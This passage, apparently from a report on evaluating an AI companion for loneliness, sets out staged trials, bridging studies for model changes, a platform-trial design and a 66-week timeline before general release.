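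The strongest objection to the plan is that the companion may help people, who would have to wait about fifteen months for it. If it reduced loneliness by 0.05 SD, roughly 30,000 of its 5 million users would escape severe loneliness, and the delay would leave them severely lonely for those months. If it instead increased loneliness by 0.10 SD, about 70,000 more people would become severely lonely. Suppose the plan would catch that harm, and that otherwise nobody would notice it for five years. Waiting would then be worthwhile if the chance of harm was above about 10%. If people would notice the harm within fifteen months anyway, the threshold is about 30%. The case for a long plan is therefore strongest for harm that users wouldn't notice and complain about.

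### When the model changes halfway through

Halfway through the AMIE study, the researchers switched the underlying model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies were slow. They expected little loss of quality and may well have been right. But each model handled only 50 of the 100 conversations. With no stops in 50 conversations, a model's true stop rate could still be as high as about 6%, compared with about 3% when all 100 are counted together.

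Back and colleagues will freeze their voice coach before the first athlete joins. They will use a dated copy of the language model, since the model behind a general product name can change without notice. Freezing is feasible for twelve weeks but unrealistic for a year, so the plan sorts changes by how much they could affect a relationship with the companion:

| Change | What the team does |
|---|---|
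| A bug fix or a new block on dangerous replies | Repeats stage 1 and carries on |
| A new underlying model with the same voice and instructions | Repeats stage 1, then runs a four-week bridging study |
| A warmer manner, or messages that the companion sends first | Returns to stage 3 |
| Access for minors | Returns to stage 2 |

In a bridging study, the team randomly assigns existing users to the old or new model and applies the same 0.10 SD margin to loneliness after four weeks. It also compares early markers such as attachment and satisfaction with friends. The study can detect a large worsening, but it can't show that the new model would have passed a twelve-week trial unless those markers turn out to be good surrogates.

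The team should compare each new model with both the version it replaces and the version that passed stage 3, because small changes can add up unnoticed. The company therefore has to keep the stage 3 version running.

A platform trial would be more efficient, since it keeps one comparison group going while new versions join and old ones leave. British hospitals tested COVID-19 treatments this way in the RECOVERY trial. Adding a version takes 1,240 more people, instead of the 2,480 needed for a separate trial, provided enough people are still joining the comparison group. The team should compare a version that joins in October only with people who entered the comparison group from October onwards, because loneliness may change with the seasons.

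### Sixty-six weeks

| Stage | Preparation | Use or testing | Analysis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 1 week | 2 weeks | 1 week | 4 weeks |
| Supervised adults | 2 weeks | 9 weeks, including a one-week pause | 1 week | 12 weeks |
| Registered trial | 4 weeks | 12 weeks | 4 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Release by town | Done during the registered trial | 26 weeks | 4 weeks | 30 weeks |
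| **Before general release** | **7 weeks** | **49 weeks** | **10 weeks** | **66 weeks** |
| Holdout | None | 52 weeks | 4 weeks | 56 weeks |

The company could save up to six weeks by preparing the second and third stages while the previous stage is still running. If it shortened the 49 weeks of use and testing, it would learn less about harm that develops slowly.

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model in late March and late April 2025, and again in August. A team that started this plan with the March version would have finished the release by town in July 2026, eleven months after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. The whole plan takes too long to run for every model, so it makes more sense to run it once for a new kind of product, such as the companion, and use bridging studies for later models.

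Even a bridging study would take about eight weeks, including the repeat of stage 1 and the analysis, which is too slow for a company that changes its model every month. Such a company could release safety fixes immediately and hold changes to the companion's manner or underlying model for three or four release dates a year.
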